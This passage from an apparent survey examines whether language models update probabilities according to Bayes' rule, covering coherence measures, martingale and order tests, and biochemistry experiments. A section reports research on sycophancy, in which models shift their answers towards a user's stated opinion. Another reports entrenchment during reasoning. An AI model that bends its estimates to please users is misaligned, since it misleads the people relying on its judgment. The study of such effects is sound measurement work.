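| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
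| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

Larger models had higher coefficients. Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. Imran and colleagues conclude that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' rule.

But correlation ignores the size of the updates. A model that always moved exactly 30% as far as its own likelihoods implied would have a correlation coefficient of 1. In the problem with two rain forecasters, where the exact posterior is 0.775, it would move from 0.5 to only 0.59. Its excess Brier score would be 0.034, about twice that of the model that answered 0.90. A model that always moved three times too far would also have a coefficient of 1, and would answer 0.976 in the same problem.

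The slope in the table is the average observed update per unit of expected update, so a perfect Bayesian has a slope of 1. Every model's slope was below 0.5, which looks like severe under-updating.

Some of the shortfall may come from noise. The probability of a long phrase depends on many details of wording that have nothing to do with the author, and random error in the expected updates flattens the slope. If half their variance were noise, even a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of about 0.5. If the random errors are independent, the true slope lies between the measured slope and the measured slope divided by the squared correlation. For the largest Qwen model, that range is 0.48 to 0.87, so noise could explain much of its shortfall but not all of it. For the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models, noise could explain the whole shortfall. Imran and colleagues found that slopes were lowest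 for the least probable pieces of evidence, which fits this explanation, but they did not determine the cause.

A perfect predictor of text could also fail the test. People who name a favourite author and then describe their taste may differ from people who describe their taste first. The prior and likelihood come from text that names the author first, and the posterior comes from text that describes the taste first, so the three numbers needn't satisfy Bayes' rule even if each is an accurate prediction of what people write.

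### An earlier version with the opposite result

In an earlier version of the paper, Imran and colleagues reported that larger models were less coherent, the opposite of what they had expected. They had used a different measure, the Bayesian Coherence Error, which is the average of

(expected update − observed update)²

In a summary of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, co-author Riccardo Campanella gives several possible explanations for that result. One is the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Another is that token probabilities may be a poor proxy for beliefs about abstract propositions.

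The two results can both be true, because the error grows with the size of the updates. Suppose a small model barely associates authors with tastes, so its expected update is 0.2, and its observed update is 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01. A larger model that associates them more strongly has an expected update of 2 and an observed update of 1.5, for a squared error of 0.25. The larger model made 75% of its expected update, compared with 50% for the small model, but its squared error is 25 times as big.

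The figures in the later version show that a more coherent model could easily have a higher raw error. If updates average about zero, a model's slope and correlation determine its squared error as a share of the variance of its expected updates. That share is 0.84 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.46 for the largest Qwen model, so Qwen is considerably more coherent for the size of its updates. Its raw error would still be higher if its expected updates were typically more than about 36% larger than GPT-2's.

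The case against the old measure is sound, although changing measures after an unwelcome result invites suspicion. Imran and colleagues show that a model giving every token the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, and therefore a perfect error score of zero. They also varied the temperature, which stretches or compresses a model's probabilities without retraining it, and found that the correlation changed less than the error. This makes sense, because halving every update would cut the squared error to a quarter and leave the correlation unchanged.

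The new measure is also incomplete, as the 30% example shows, so the later conclusion depends on the slopes as well. The slopes mostly rose modestly with model size, but fell in the GPT-2 family. The evidence suggests that larger models are more coherent, at least among pretrained-only models of up to about 14 billion parameters. It doesn't show that their updates come close to Bayes' rule, since even the largest Qwen model updated in the opposite direction to the one its own likelihoods implied about a quarter of the time.

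### When breaking Bayes' rule improves the score

A model can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still give bad answers if its likelihoods are wrong. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a heuristic the model had learned. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian computation.

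Their measure is the information processing gap, which Apple's summary of the study by Chen and colleagues defines as "the deviation from Bayes updates". The idea comes from Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 described Bayes' rule as a way of processing information without loss. The inputs are the prior π and the likelihood L of each hypothesis. The outputs are the reported probability q of each hypothesis and the overall probability m of the evidence. Zellner compares the logarithms of inputs and outputs, averaged over the hypotheses with weights q, and the difference is

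Σ q ln[q × m / (π × L)] = Σ q ln(q / p*)

where p* = π × L / m is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. This is a KL divergence, so it is zero if q equals p* and positive otherwise. Bayes' rule is therefore the only rule with no gap. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) adds the caution that this result depends on how Zellner chose to measure information, and that other measures lead to other rules.

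When researchers apply this formula to language models, π and L are the model's own prior and likelihoods, and the result does not depend on what is true. Filbry and colleagues describe the Chen study as measuring KL divergence from the product of the model's stated priors and likelihoods, over four fixed hypotheses.

The example of the two rain forecasters shows how a model can improve its Brier score by departing from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model believes that each forecaster is right 90% of the time, when the true rate is 65%. The exact posterior is still 0.775, but the model's likelihood ratio is 9 for each report and 81 for the two together, so applying Bayes' rule to its own beliefs gives 81/82, or 0.988. The table compares that answer with three others the same model might give.

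| Model's answer | Gap from its own Bayesian posterior (nats) | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.988 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.050 |
| 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.0006 |
| 0.50 | 1.52 | 0.076 |

The answer of 0.80 breaks Bayes' rule by a wide margin, but its excess is about a seventieth of the coherent answer's. Any answer between about 0.57 and 0.98 scores better here than the coherent answer. Ignoring the evidence or exaggerating it further does not improve the score, so incoherence helps only when it happens to offset the error in the likelihoods.

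This also affects how to read the slopes that Imran and colleagues found. In log-odds, the answer of 0.80 moves 32% as far as the model's own likelihoods require. It is a severe under-update by the self-consistent reference but very slightly too high by the exact one. If models generally overestimate the strength of evidence, a slope well below 1 could be a useful correction.

Incoherent probabilities can score better than ones made coherent by exact computation, even though Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set closer to the truth. The proof doesn't identify which number to change. Here, the prior of 0.5 and the posterior of 0.80 are both good, but the reliability of 90% is too high. Lowering it to 67% makes all the answers coherent and brings it close to its true value of 65%. Exact computation keeps the 90% and replaces the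 good posterior with a bad one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified, which would mean that their likelihoods are wrong, as in this example. That is reasonable, but there are two other possible explanations. The likelihoods a model states may not accurately reflect whatever its direct answer depends on. Or a researcher may combine good likelihoods wrongly, for example by double counting reports that share a source. A model that avoided this mistake in its direct answer would then appear to under-update.

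Under all three explanations, a system that asks a model for likelihoods and does the Bayesian calculation outside it can turn a modest error in the likelihoods into a large error in the posterior, even though the calculation is exact. Chen and colleagues propose using the gap between the model's direct answer and the calculated one as a diagnostic for such systems. When the gap is large, someone has to find out which answer is better.

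### Pressure from the user

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user too readily, is hard to distinguish from good updating because a user's opinion can be real evidence. Atwell and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking for the same posterior with three prompts. The first gives the evidence and no opinion. The second says that a named third party believes the outcome will happen because of that evidence. The third attributes this belief to the user, with the words "I believe". The outcomes include how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral and whether a custom is acceptable.

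All six models' answers moved towards the user's view when the user replaced the third party in the prompt. When the researchers asked directly for a percentage, the shift in log-odds was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, which would raise a probability of 50% to 52% and 76% respectively. This comparison needs no reference posterior, but it assumes that the user is no better informed than a stranger, which seems fair for these prompts.

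The researchers also compare each answer with the self-consistent reference, using root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap. With no opinion in the prompt, this error ranged from 0.197 for GPT-4o mini to 0.454 for Mistral 7B. Even the smallest error is large, since it corresponds to an average squared gap of 0.039, more than double the excess of the model that answered 0.90 for rain.

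User pressure made almost no difference to the overall error of the two commercial models, which hid large changes in opposite directions:

| Change in error when the user states an opinion | All cases | Model had over-updated | Model had under-updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.012 | +0.097 | −0.104 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.004 | +0.032 | −0.091 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.037 | +0.213 | −0.087 |

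Atwell and colleagues call the improvement in the last column a "compensatory distortion". If the reference is 70% and a model answers 60%, a user who pushes it to 68% reduces its error, although the model has not reasoned any better. As with the answer of 0.80 above, one mistake offsets another.

Much of this pattern follows from how the researchers chose the cases. The over-updating group contains only answers that were already above the reference and then rose further under pressure, so their error had to increase. In the under-updating group, error falls unless pressure moves the answer past the reference by more than it originally fell short. The direction of the change in error is therefore weak evidence about how models reason, though its size is informative.

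The reference also stays the same when the prompt adds the user's opinion, so it gives that opinion no weight as evidence. A model that sensibly raised its probability a little would therefore count as less Bayesian. This makes the comparison with the third party better evidence of sycophancy.

### Likelihoods of exactly zero

Models often assign something a probability of zero, and a single zero can decide the whole comparison. The clearest case is *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, September 2026), which replicated psychology experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the probability that the man is the doctor, then estimates it again after being told that he (or, in other sessions, the woman) recently performed surgery.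 It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the self-consistent posterior 100%, so any lower answer violates Bayes' rule. People in the original study thought that some nurses perform surgery, so their ratios were finite. A second experiment asked about pilots and flight attendants who talk to air traffic control, and the ratio was infinite in 99.0% of GPT-4o's trials and 95.6% of Claude's.

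The order of the questions strongly affected whether a violation appeared. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were exactly 100% when it estimated the percentages first, but the median was 95% when it gave its posterior first. An answer of 95% is quite sensible. From a prior of two in three, it implies a likelihood ratio of 9.5, which would fit if 38% of doctors and 4% of nurses performed surgery. The error is more likely in the 0% figure for nurses, which seems to be a rule ("nurses don't operate") rather than an estimate. Vitali and Banaji similarly describe the models' reasoning as rule-based, and they judge the departures from Bayes' rule to be small in practice.

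The size of the gap depends on the measure. The squared difference between 95% and 100% is only 0.0025, but Zellner's gap is infinite because the answer leaves 5% on a hypothesis that has zero probability under the model's own prior and likelihoods. As with the logarithmic score, clipping that zero makes the result depend on the bound. The gap is 0.15 nats with a bound of one in a thousand and 0.49 nats with one in a million.

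Likelihoods of zero can also make base-rate neglect undetectable. When a zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, the reference posterior is 100% whatever the prior was, so a model that ignored its prior completely would still get a perfect score.

The zero likelihoods for nurses also complicate the study's main finding. Vitali and Banaji told the models that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" considered the man more likely to be a doctor. The models rated Person X as inaccurate, unintelligent, unfair and unjust, more harshly than people did. The researchers call this hypocrisy, since the models had just used similar base rates. But if nurses never perform surgery, the man and the woman must both be doctors, and Person X is wrong. The models' disagreement with Person X is therefore consistent with the likelihoods they gave for nurses, though the lowest possible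 fairness rating is hard to justify.

Atwell and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. They dropped 6.3% of their reference posteriors because the model's prior and likelihoods gave the evidence zero probability, which makes Bayes' rule divide zero by zero. Another 16.7% were exactly 0 or 1, and they warn that these values can magnify or mask the effect of user pressure.

Rounding alone can produce such cases, especially for detailed evidence that is improbable under every hypothesis. Suppose a model would give a scenario a 2% chance if a negotiation succeeds and a 0.4% chance if it fails. With a prior of 50%, the posterior is 83%. If the model rounds to whole percentages, it answers 2% and 0%, and the reference becomes 100%. A correct answer of 83% then has an error of 17 points. Asking directly for the likelihood ratio ("how many times more probable is this if they reach a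 deal?") would avoid the problem, but the model might answer that question badly.

### More accurate priors, less coherent answers

Atwell and colleagues also found that making a model's priors more accurate can make its answers less coherent. They had true outcomes for some of the priors and scored those priors against them. When they asked models directly for a percentage, the average Brier score was 0.296, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Recalibrating the priors, by replacing each stated probability with one that better fitted the observed frequencies, improved the score to 0.158. But the answers became less coherent when they replaced only the priors, because the posteriors still corresponded to the old ones.

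They fixed this by multiplying the odds of each posterior by the same factor that had changed the odds of its prior. The error then fell below its original level. This sounds like an improvement in updating, but the procedure can't provide one. It multiplies the odds of the stated posterior and of the reference by the same number, so the distance between them in log-odds stays exactly the same, except where a probability is 0 or 1. The squared error fell because both numbers moved to parts of the scale where the same log-odds error counts for less, or because fewer references were stuck at 0 or 1. (The share stuck there dropped from 16.7% to 4.9%.)

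Comparing a model's posterior with its own prior and likelihoods measures whether its answers are coherent, not whether they are accurate. It can show that the answers can't all be right, but researchers need an exact reference or enough real outcomes to find out which one is wrong.

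## Testing whether updates depend on order or can be predicted

Comparing a model's posterior with its own prior and likelihoods doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but one bad likelihood can spoil the comparison. Some tests need neither the answer nor the likelihoods, because they check two properties that a Bayesian's probabilities have regardless of how strong the evidence is. The next piece of evidence doesn't change the probability on average, and the order of independent pieces of evidence doesn't affect the final probability.

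### The martingale property and exchangeability

Suppose the chance of rain is 20% and a forecaster is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. Before hearing her forecast, a Bayesian can work out what probability of rain they would assign after each possible forecast.

| Forecast | Probability of hearing it | Posterior probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% | 50% |
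| Dry | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% | 5.9% |

The two posteriors, weighted by how likely they are, average 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 20%, which is the prior. A fall is more likely than a rise in this example, but the rise is bigger, so they cancel out. The average equals the prior for any evidence, because the probability of a piece of evidence E times the posterior P(H|E) is the probability that E and H are both true, and adding this up over every possible E gives P(H). This is called the martingale property. It means that a Bayesian's expected future probability equals the current one, so someone who expects to become more confident should already be more confident now.

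These averages use the Bayesian's own probabilities, which may not match how often events really happen. If it actually rains on 40% of such days, she will hear "rain" 44% of the time and her probability will rise from 20% to 25% on average, even though she applies Bayes' rule perfectly. So in a test on real events, predictable updates can come from a bad prior or bad likelihoods as well as from bad inference.

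The other property is exchangeability. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. Flips of a coin with a fixed bias are exchangeable, and a Bayesian who knows this must reach the same posterior whatever order the flips come in, because Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods together. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that order doesn't affect the posterior when examples are independent given the hypothesis. It also lists cases where order may carry information, such as when the source changes over time or someone chooses each experiment after seeing the last result.

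Exchangeable predictions always have the martingale property, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the coin forecaster who halves her old counts at every flip passes the martingale test. After one head, she gives heads a 75% chance. Another head would raise that to 87.5% and a tail would lower it to 37.5%, so her expected next forecast is 0.75 × 87.5% + 0.25 × 37.5% = 75%, the same as her current one. Only a test of order catches this kind of forgetting. She gives heads a 9% chance after a head followed by three tails, but 53% after three tails followed by a head. A Bayesian who started with every bias equally likely would give 33% both times.

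### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without retraining. Several researchers had proposed that this is implicit Bayesian inference, in which the model infers a hidden property behind the examples, such as a coin's bias, and uses it to make predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this proposal with the martingale property.

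Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients. Halfway through, the company uses a model to simulate the other 50 patients to decide whether to stop early. The simulated patients add no new information, so the model's prediction for patient 100 should be the same, on average, whether or not it first simulates patients 51 to 99. If the average prediction changes, the model is treating its own simulated patients as real data, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

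In the experiments, a model reads some observations and then continues the sequence by itself many times over. Falck and colleagues calculate three statistics from these continuations:

- The average imagined value should be the same early and late in the continuation.
- An imagined value should be as closely related to one several steps later as to the next one.
- The estimates of the hidden quantity from different continuations should spread out less when the model has read more real data. Four times the data should roughly halve the spread.

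They compare the first two with the range from a simulated Bayesian that continues the sequence in the same way. The models tested were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tests, GPT-4.

| Task | Real observations | Imagined observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with a bias of 30%, 50% or 70% | 50 | 25 | Most models inside the Bayesian range, GPT-4 outside it at 30% and 50% |
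| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model outside except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diseases, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both outside |

On the third statistic, the spread shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but close to that rate for Mistral and the larger GPT-3. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

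These tests have falsified the claim that language models follow Bayes' rule exactly. But hardly anyone expects them to, and small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each imagined step would make at least one error in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues make this argument, so they mostly used short continuations and removed outliers. Even with these precautions, a statistic outside the Bayesian range can show that a model deviates from Bayes' rule but not whether the deviation matters.

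The test also depends on how well a model samples. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin flips than the larger GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason. Tuned models are known to sample less accurately than their pretrained versions, so some of the violations may come from difficulty generating random flips rather than from a failure to learn from the real ones.

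### What averaging over orderings restores

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and ask how much it costs them. Their answer is a formula for the KL divergence from the exact posterior:

average divergence for one ordering = divergence of the order-averaged prediction + order-averaging gain

The gain is zero if order makes no difference to the model, and positive otherwise. This is the logarithmic version of splitting the excess Brier score into (m − b)² + Var(q), except that the probabilities vary across orderings instead of runs.

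Chlon and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 read 256 coin flips written as zeros and ones. The divergence from the exact posterior was 0.020 bits for the version with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. (To avoid infinite penalties, they first mixed each prediction with 1% of a fifty-fifty guess.) After averaging over orderings, the divergences were about 0.002 and 0.001 bits. They measured this second pair in the opposite direction, from the model to the posterior, but the direction matters little for divergences this small.

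So order accounts for most of the error on coins. With a single ordering, the smaller model's average error was about 4 percentage points. That is small but not negligible after 256 flips, because counting the heads usually gives a fair coin's bias to within about 3 points.

Averaging over every ordering makes any predictor exchangeable, even a terrible one. For example, a program could always assign 100% probability to the next coin flip matching the last one. If 7 of 10 flips were heads, the last flip is a head in 70% of the orderings, so the program's order-averaged prediction for heads is 70%. The exact posterior from a uniform prior is 67%, which makes the averaged program look almost perfectly Bayesian. But on any single ordering the program predicts 0% or 100%, and its excess Brier score averages 0.21. "Bayesian in expectation" therefore describes an average that few users see. Chlon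 and colleagues' formula does penalize the program, because its order-averaging gain would be enormous, so the claim holds only to the extent that the measured gain is small.

After 256 flips, it is also hard to tell a Bayesian from someone who just counts heads, because both give nearly the same answer, so Chlon and colleagues looked at shorter sequences. After four flips, the smaller Qwen model's averaged prediction was closer to the Bayesian posterior than to the raw frequency of heads, by 0.134 bits. Unlike raw frequency, the model doesn't give a probability of zero to outcomes that haven't happened yet. The model was much harder to distinguish from a method that adds one to the counts of heads and tails, but that method is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior.

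The harm from using a single arbitrary order varied a lot across practical tasks. Chlon and colleagues put eight worked examples before each of 1,200 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and shuffled the examples 16 ways. Averaging the model's predictions over these orders lowered the logarithmic penalty only from 0.7235 to 0.7212, with no detectable change in accuracy. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order. On multiple-choice questions made from the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, averaging over eight orders improved the Brier score, summed over all the options, from 0.805 to 0.792. When the prompt contained a set of documents to answer from, the gain from averaging over orders was 0.104 nats for Qwen but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B.

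Much of the order effect comes from how transformers, the usual design for language models, tag each token with its position. When Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without these tags, order made no difference beyond rounding error. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they restarted the position count at each example, which cut the variance between orderings by a factor of 21. But the model's predictions became slightly worse, with a logarithmic penalty of 0.636 instead of 0.616, so reducing order dependence doesn't guarantee better updating.

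Predictions should sometimes depend on the order of the evidence. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shuffled the earlier trials of psychology experiments 50 times and checked whether predictions of a participant's next answer changed. Fine-tuned models' predictions barely changed when the trials were independent, but they did change, correctly, when each offer depended on the participant's previous choice.

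### Asking the same question again and again

Falck and colleagues used coins and bell curves, which are far from what most people ask a chatbot about. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer one question many times in a row, and recorded the token probabilities of the options before each answer. The model's earlier answers contain no new information about the question, so the average probabilities should stay constant.

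The model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues found two methods that each reduced the drift. In one, they asked the question separately a few times and put those "seed answers" in the prompt. In the other, they fine-tuned the model to make its early probabilities match its own later ones. The drift was smallest when they used both.

The settled probabilities are not necessarily better. The Brier scores below are for Llama and sum the squared errors over all the options.

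| Method | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: Brier | AI2-ARC: Brier | TinyMMLU: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 78.0% | 0.345 | 0.298 | 0.563 |
| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 0.643 | 0.522 | 0.625 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.432 | 0.328 | 0.509 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.330 | 0.287 | 0.512 |

Without seeds, the model drifted away from a good answer and settled on a much worse one. With seeds, it was as accurate as when asked once, but its Brier score was better on only one of the three benchmarks. Fine-tuning with five seeds beat asking once on all three, though only slightly on two. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a coherent series of probabilities need not be calibrated.

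The settling is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that ignores the question can have the martingale property exactly. Suppose it repeats each past answer in proportion to how often that answer has appeared. After three As and one C, it gives A a probability of 75%. This rises to 80% if the next answer is A (a 75% chance) and falls to 60% if it is C (a 25% chance), so the expected probability is still 75%. A language model given a long list of its own answers may be doing something similar, and Kim and colleagues tentatively attribute the settling to a feedback loop of this kind.

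### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the property to written reasoning. They were interested in entrenchment, the tendency of a model to argue itself further into whatever it thought at the start. They fit a straight line to many updates,

update = M × prior + constant + error

and call the slope M the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian with correct beliefs M is zero. If M is 0.1, a model that starts 20 points higher on one question than on another will, on average, move 2 points further up at the next step.

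The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and three kinds of question: forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a submitted paper. The models reasoned either step by step or by debating a copy of themselves. The system prompt either encouraged critical thinking, told the model to argue only for its existing belief, or was absent.

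With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. Because these slopes are per reasoning step, the effect can build up. Debate did better on forecasts, where none of its 18 slopes was distinguishable from zero.

He and colleagues also compared the size of the slope with the Brier score. In forecasting, combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method with larger slopes had higher, meaning worse, Brier scores. For step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, while a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score above 0.25. They found no such relation for paper decisions. Opinions have no right answer to score against.

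In forecasting, larger slopes went with worse Brier scores. This counts against the explanation that slopes are positive because models start out too cautious, for example saying 60% when they should say 80%, and become more confident as they think. If that extra confidence were justified, larger slopes should go with better Brier scores. The explanation could still hold for the opinions, where the slopes were largest.

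I would worry more about how they measured the beliefs.

GPT-4o, acting as a judge, read the tested model's finished reasoning and assigned a probability to every step, including the starting one, so these are not the tested model's own probabilities. It was told to use only the steps up to that point, but it could see the whole argument. If a judge lets the conclusion influence the starting probability, the slope becomes positive even for a perfect Bayesian. Suppose true priors have a variance of 0.04, updates have a variance of 0.01, and the judge records each prior a fifth of the way towards the final belief. The slope is then about +0.04, as large as the average He and colleagues found for forecasts. They report that other judges, including two people, mostly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88), but those judges did the same task and could make the same mistake.

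The system prompts also had unexpected effects on the score. All three negative slopes in step-by-step reasoning came from the prompt that told models to argue only for their existing belief, even though that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. Averaged over all results, its slope was 0.082, compared with 0.075 with no system prompt.

### Noise in the measured prior

Random error in the measured probabilities distorts the slope too, in the opposite direction. The measured prior is the true prior plus an error. The measured update is the later probability minus the measured prior, so it contains the same error with a minus sign. A prior that happens to come out too high is therefore followed by an apparent fall. For a perfect Bayesian, the expected slope is

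−(variance of the noise) / (variance of the true priors + variance of the noise)

If the noise has a variance of 0.01 and the true priors have a variance of 0.04, this is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. A researcher who didn't know about the noise would conclude that the Bayesian overreacts to evidence.

Realistic amounts of noise can noticeably shift the slope. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two runs of the same forecasting system on the same questions differed by 6 percentage points on average. If the errors are normally distributed, this implies a noise variance of about 0.003. With the same spread of priors, that noise would shift the slope by about −0.07, which is larger in magnitude than most of the slopes He and colleagues found for forecasts.

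Independent noise shifts the slope in the negative direction, so it can't explain the positive slopes and, if anything, would have hidden some of the entrenchment. But the judge filled in all the steps of an argument at once, so its errors were probably similar from step to step. Errors that stay the same cancel out of the update and only pull the slope towards zero.

### Movement and Bayes risk

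Economists use another test based on the martingale property. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a person's probability moves with how much more certain the person becomes. If p is the current probability and p′ the next one, then for a Bayesian

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)]

The first step works because the expected value of p′ is p. The right-hand side is the expected fall in p(1 − p), the Bayes risk under the Brier score. So a Bayesian's squared movement should, on average, equal the improvement in the Brier score she expects from the evidence. In the example with a 20% chance of rain, the expected squared movement is 0.32 × 0.300² + 0.68 × 0.141² = 0.042, and the Bayes risk also falls by 0.042, from 0.160 to an average of 0.118.

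Excess movement is the amount beliefs move minus the fall in uncertainty. It is positive for people who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain, and negative for people who become certain with too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that, after a single signal, overreaction and base-rate neglect make it positive, while underreaction and confirmation bias make it negative. The sign alone is therefore not enough to tell which bias in each pair is present. In forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

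The equality holds whatever process generates the evidence, so researchers can pool updates from different questions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) points out that researchers can also sort the updates by the strength of the evidence and check each group separately.

The test misses predictable updates that start at 50%. If someone always moves from 50% to 75%, her squared movement is 0.0625, and her p(1 − p) falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.1875. Her excess movement is therefore zero, even though her next update is predictable. Noise is also a problem, because it adds twice its variance to the movement at each step. A noise variance of 0.01 would add 0.02, about half of the real movement in the rain example.

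Passing these tests shows that a forecaster's probabilities lack certain faults, but not that they are accurate. A forecaster who never updates passes all of them, whether she stays at 50% or at 99%. Her movement, the fall in her uncertainty and the slope of her updates are all zero, and the order of the evidence doesn't affect her probability. In the earlier problem with two rain forecasters, staying at 50% had nearly five times the excess Brier score of over-updating to 90%.

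### Overreaction in biochemistry experiments

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used both the slope and excess movement, and corrected both for noise. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions by choosing a few experiments at a time and seeing the results. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read their reasoning at each step and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination.

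To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues bring in the probability from one step earlier, b₍ₜ₋₁₎. They divide its covariance with the next update by its covariance with the current probability:

corrected slope = Cov(b₍ₜ₊₁₎ − b₍ₜ₎, b₍ₜ₋₁₎) / Cov(b₍ₜ₎, b₍ₜ₋₁₎)

If the errors at different steps are independent, the error in the earlier probability appears nowhere else, so the bias disappears. For excess movement they estimate the noise from the way successive movements tend to reverse each other, and subtract it. They checked both corrections on a simulated Bayesian with noise added to its probabilities:

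| Simulated Bayesian | Uncorrected | Corrected | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.035 | +0.002 | 0 |
| Excess movement | +0.024 | −0.001 | 0 |

Even after correction, the language models had negative slopes and positive excess movement at every step. They overreacted to new results and showed no sign of entrenchment. The first results moved their probabilities about three times as much as later ones. The pattern was the same when the prompt disguised the chemicals' names or removed the chemistry altogether. It was also the same when Akke and colleagues inferred the probabilities from the experiments the models chose instead of from their reasoning.

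This conflicts less with He and colleagues' finding than it seems to, because their models only thought about a question, while these models received new data at every step. Akke and colleagues treat the two findings as complementary. A model that gives too much weight to whatever is in its context, whether its own arguments or the latest results, could show both patterns.

The correction removes random noise but not systematic exaggeration, and there are signs of exaggeration here. The recorded probabilities were clearly overconfident when compared with the real best ingredients, and Akke and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the judge caused this. If the judge did, its exaggeration alone could produce apparent overreaction. Suppose a Bayesian is at 80% after one forecaster's report, and a judge that exaggerates log-odds records 90%. A report from a second, independent forecaster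 who is also right 80% of the time will leave the Bayesian at 80% on average, but the recorded probability will fall to about 83% on average because it started too high. The probabilities inferred from the models' choices make this explanation less likely, but they are also indirect estimates, since neither kind came from asking the models for a number.

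## Asking for the same belief in different ways

The chemistry experiments did not settle whether the models were overconfident or only looked that way because of the judge that read their reasoning. Most of the errors in earlier sections are ambiguous in the same way. When a model writes 90% and the exact posterior is 77.5%, it may have updated badly, or it may have a better estimate that it would give if asked differently.

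The evidence that wrong answers come from bad inference is strongest when the prompt states every number and the errors follow a pattern. For example, GPT-6 Luna answered more than half of the urn problems with the unchanged prior, and a rounding habit is unlikely to produce exactly that number so often. It would count against this explanation if the same model, with the same evidence and the same opportunity to calculate, gave the exact posterior when the question was worded differently.

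Irrelevant changes in a question's wording change models' answers, which suggests that some of the measured error may come from how the question is asked. If a model has a settled estimate, at least one of two conflicting answers misreports it, so the update that researchers score may be worse than the one the model actually made. It would count against this explanation if many differently worded questions all showed the same error, or if the answers had so little in common that no single estimate could lie behind them.

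### Goldstein's argument

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that a system that states its probabilities by predicting text can't be coherent, however well it is trained. He starts with a model whose token probabilities are fully coherent. When asked about two events, A and B, that can't both happen, the model spreads its probability over three coherent hypotheses about how likely they are.

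| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
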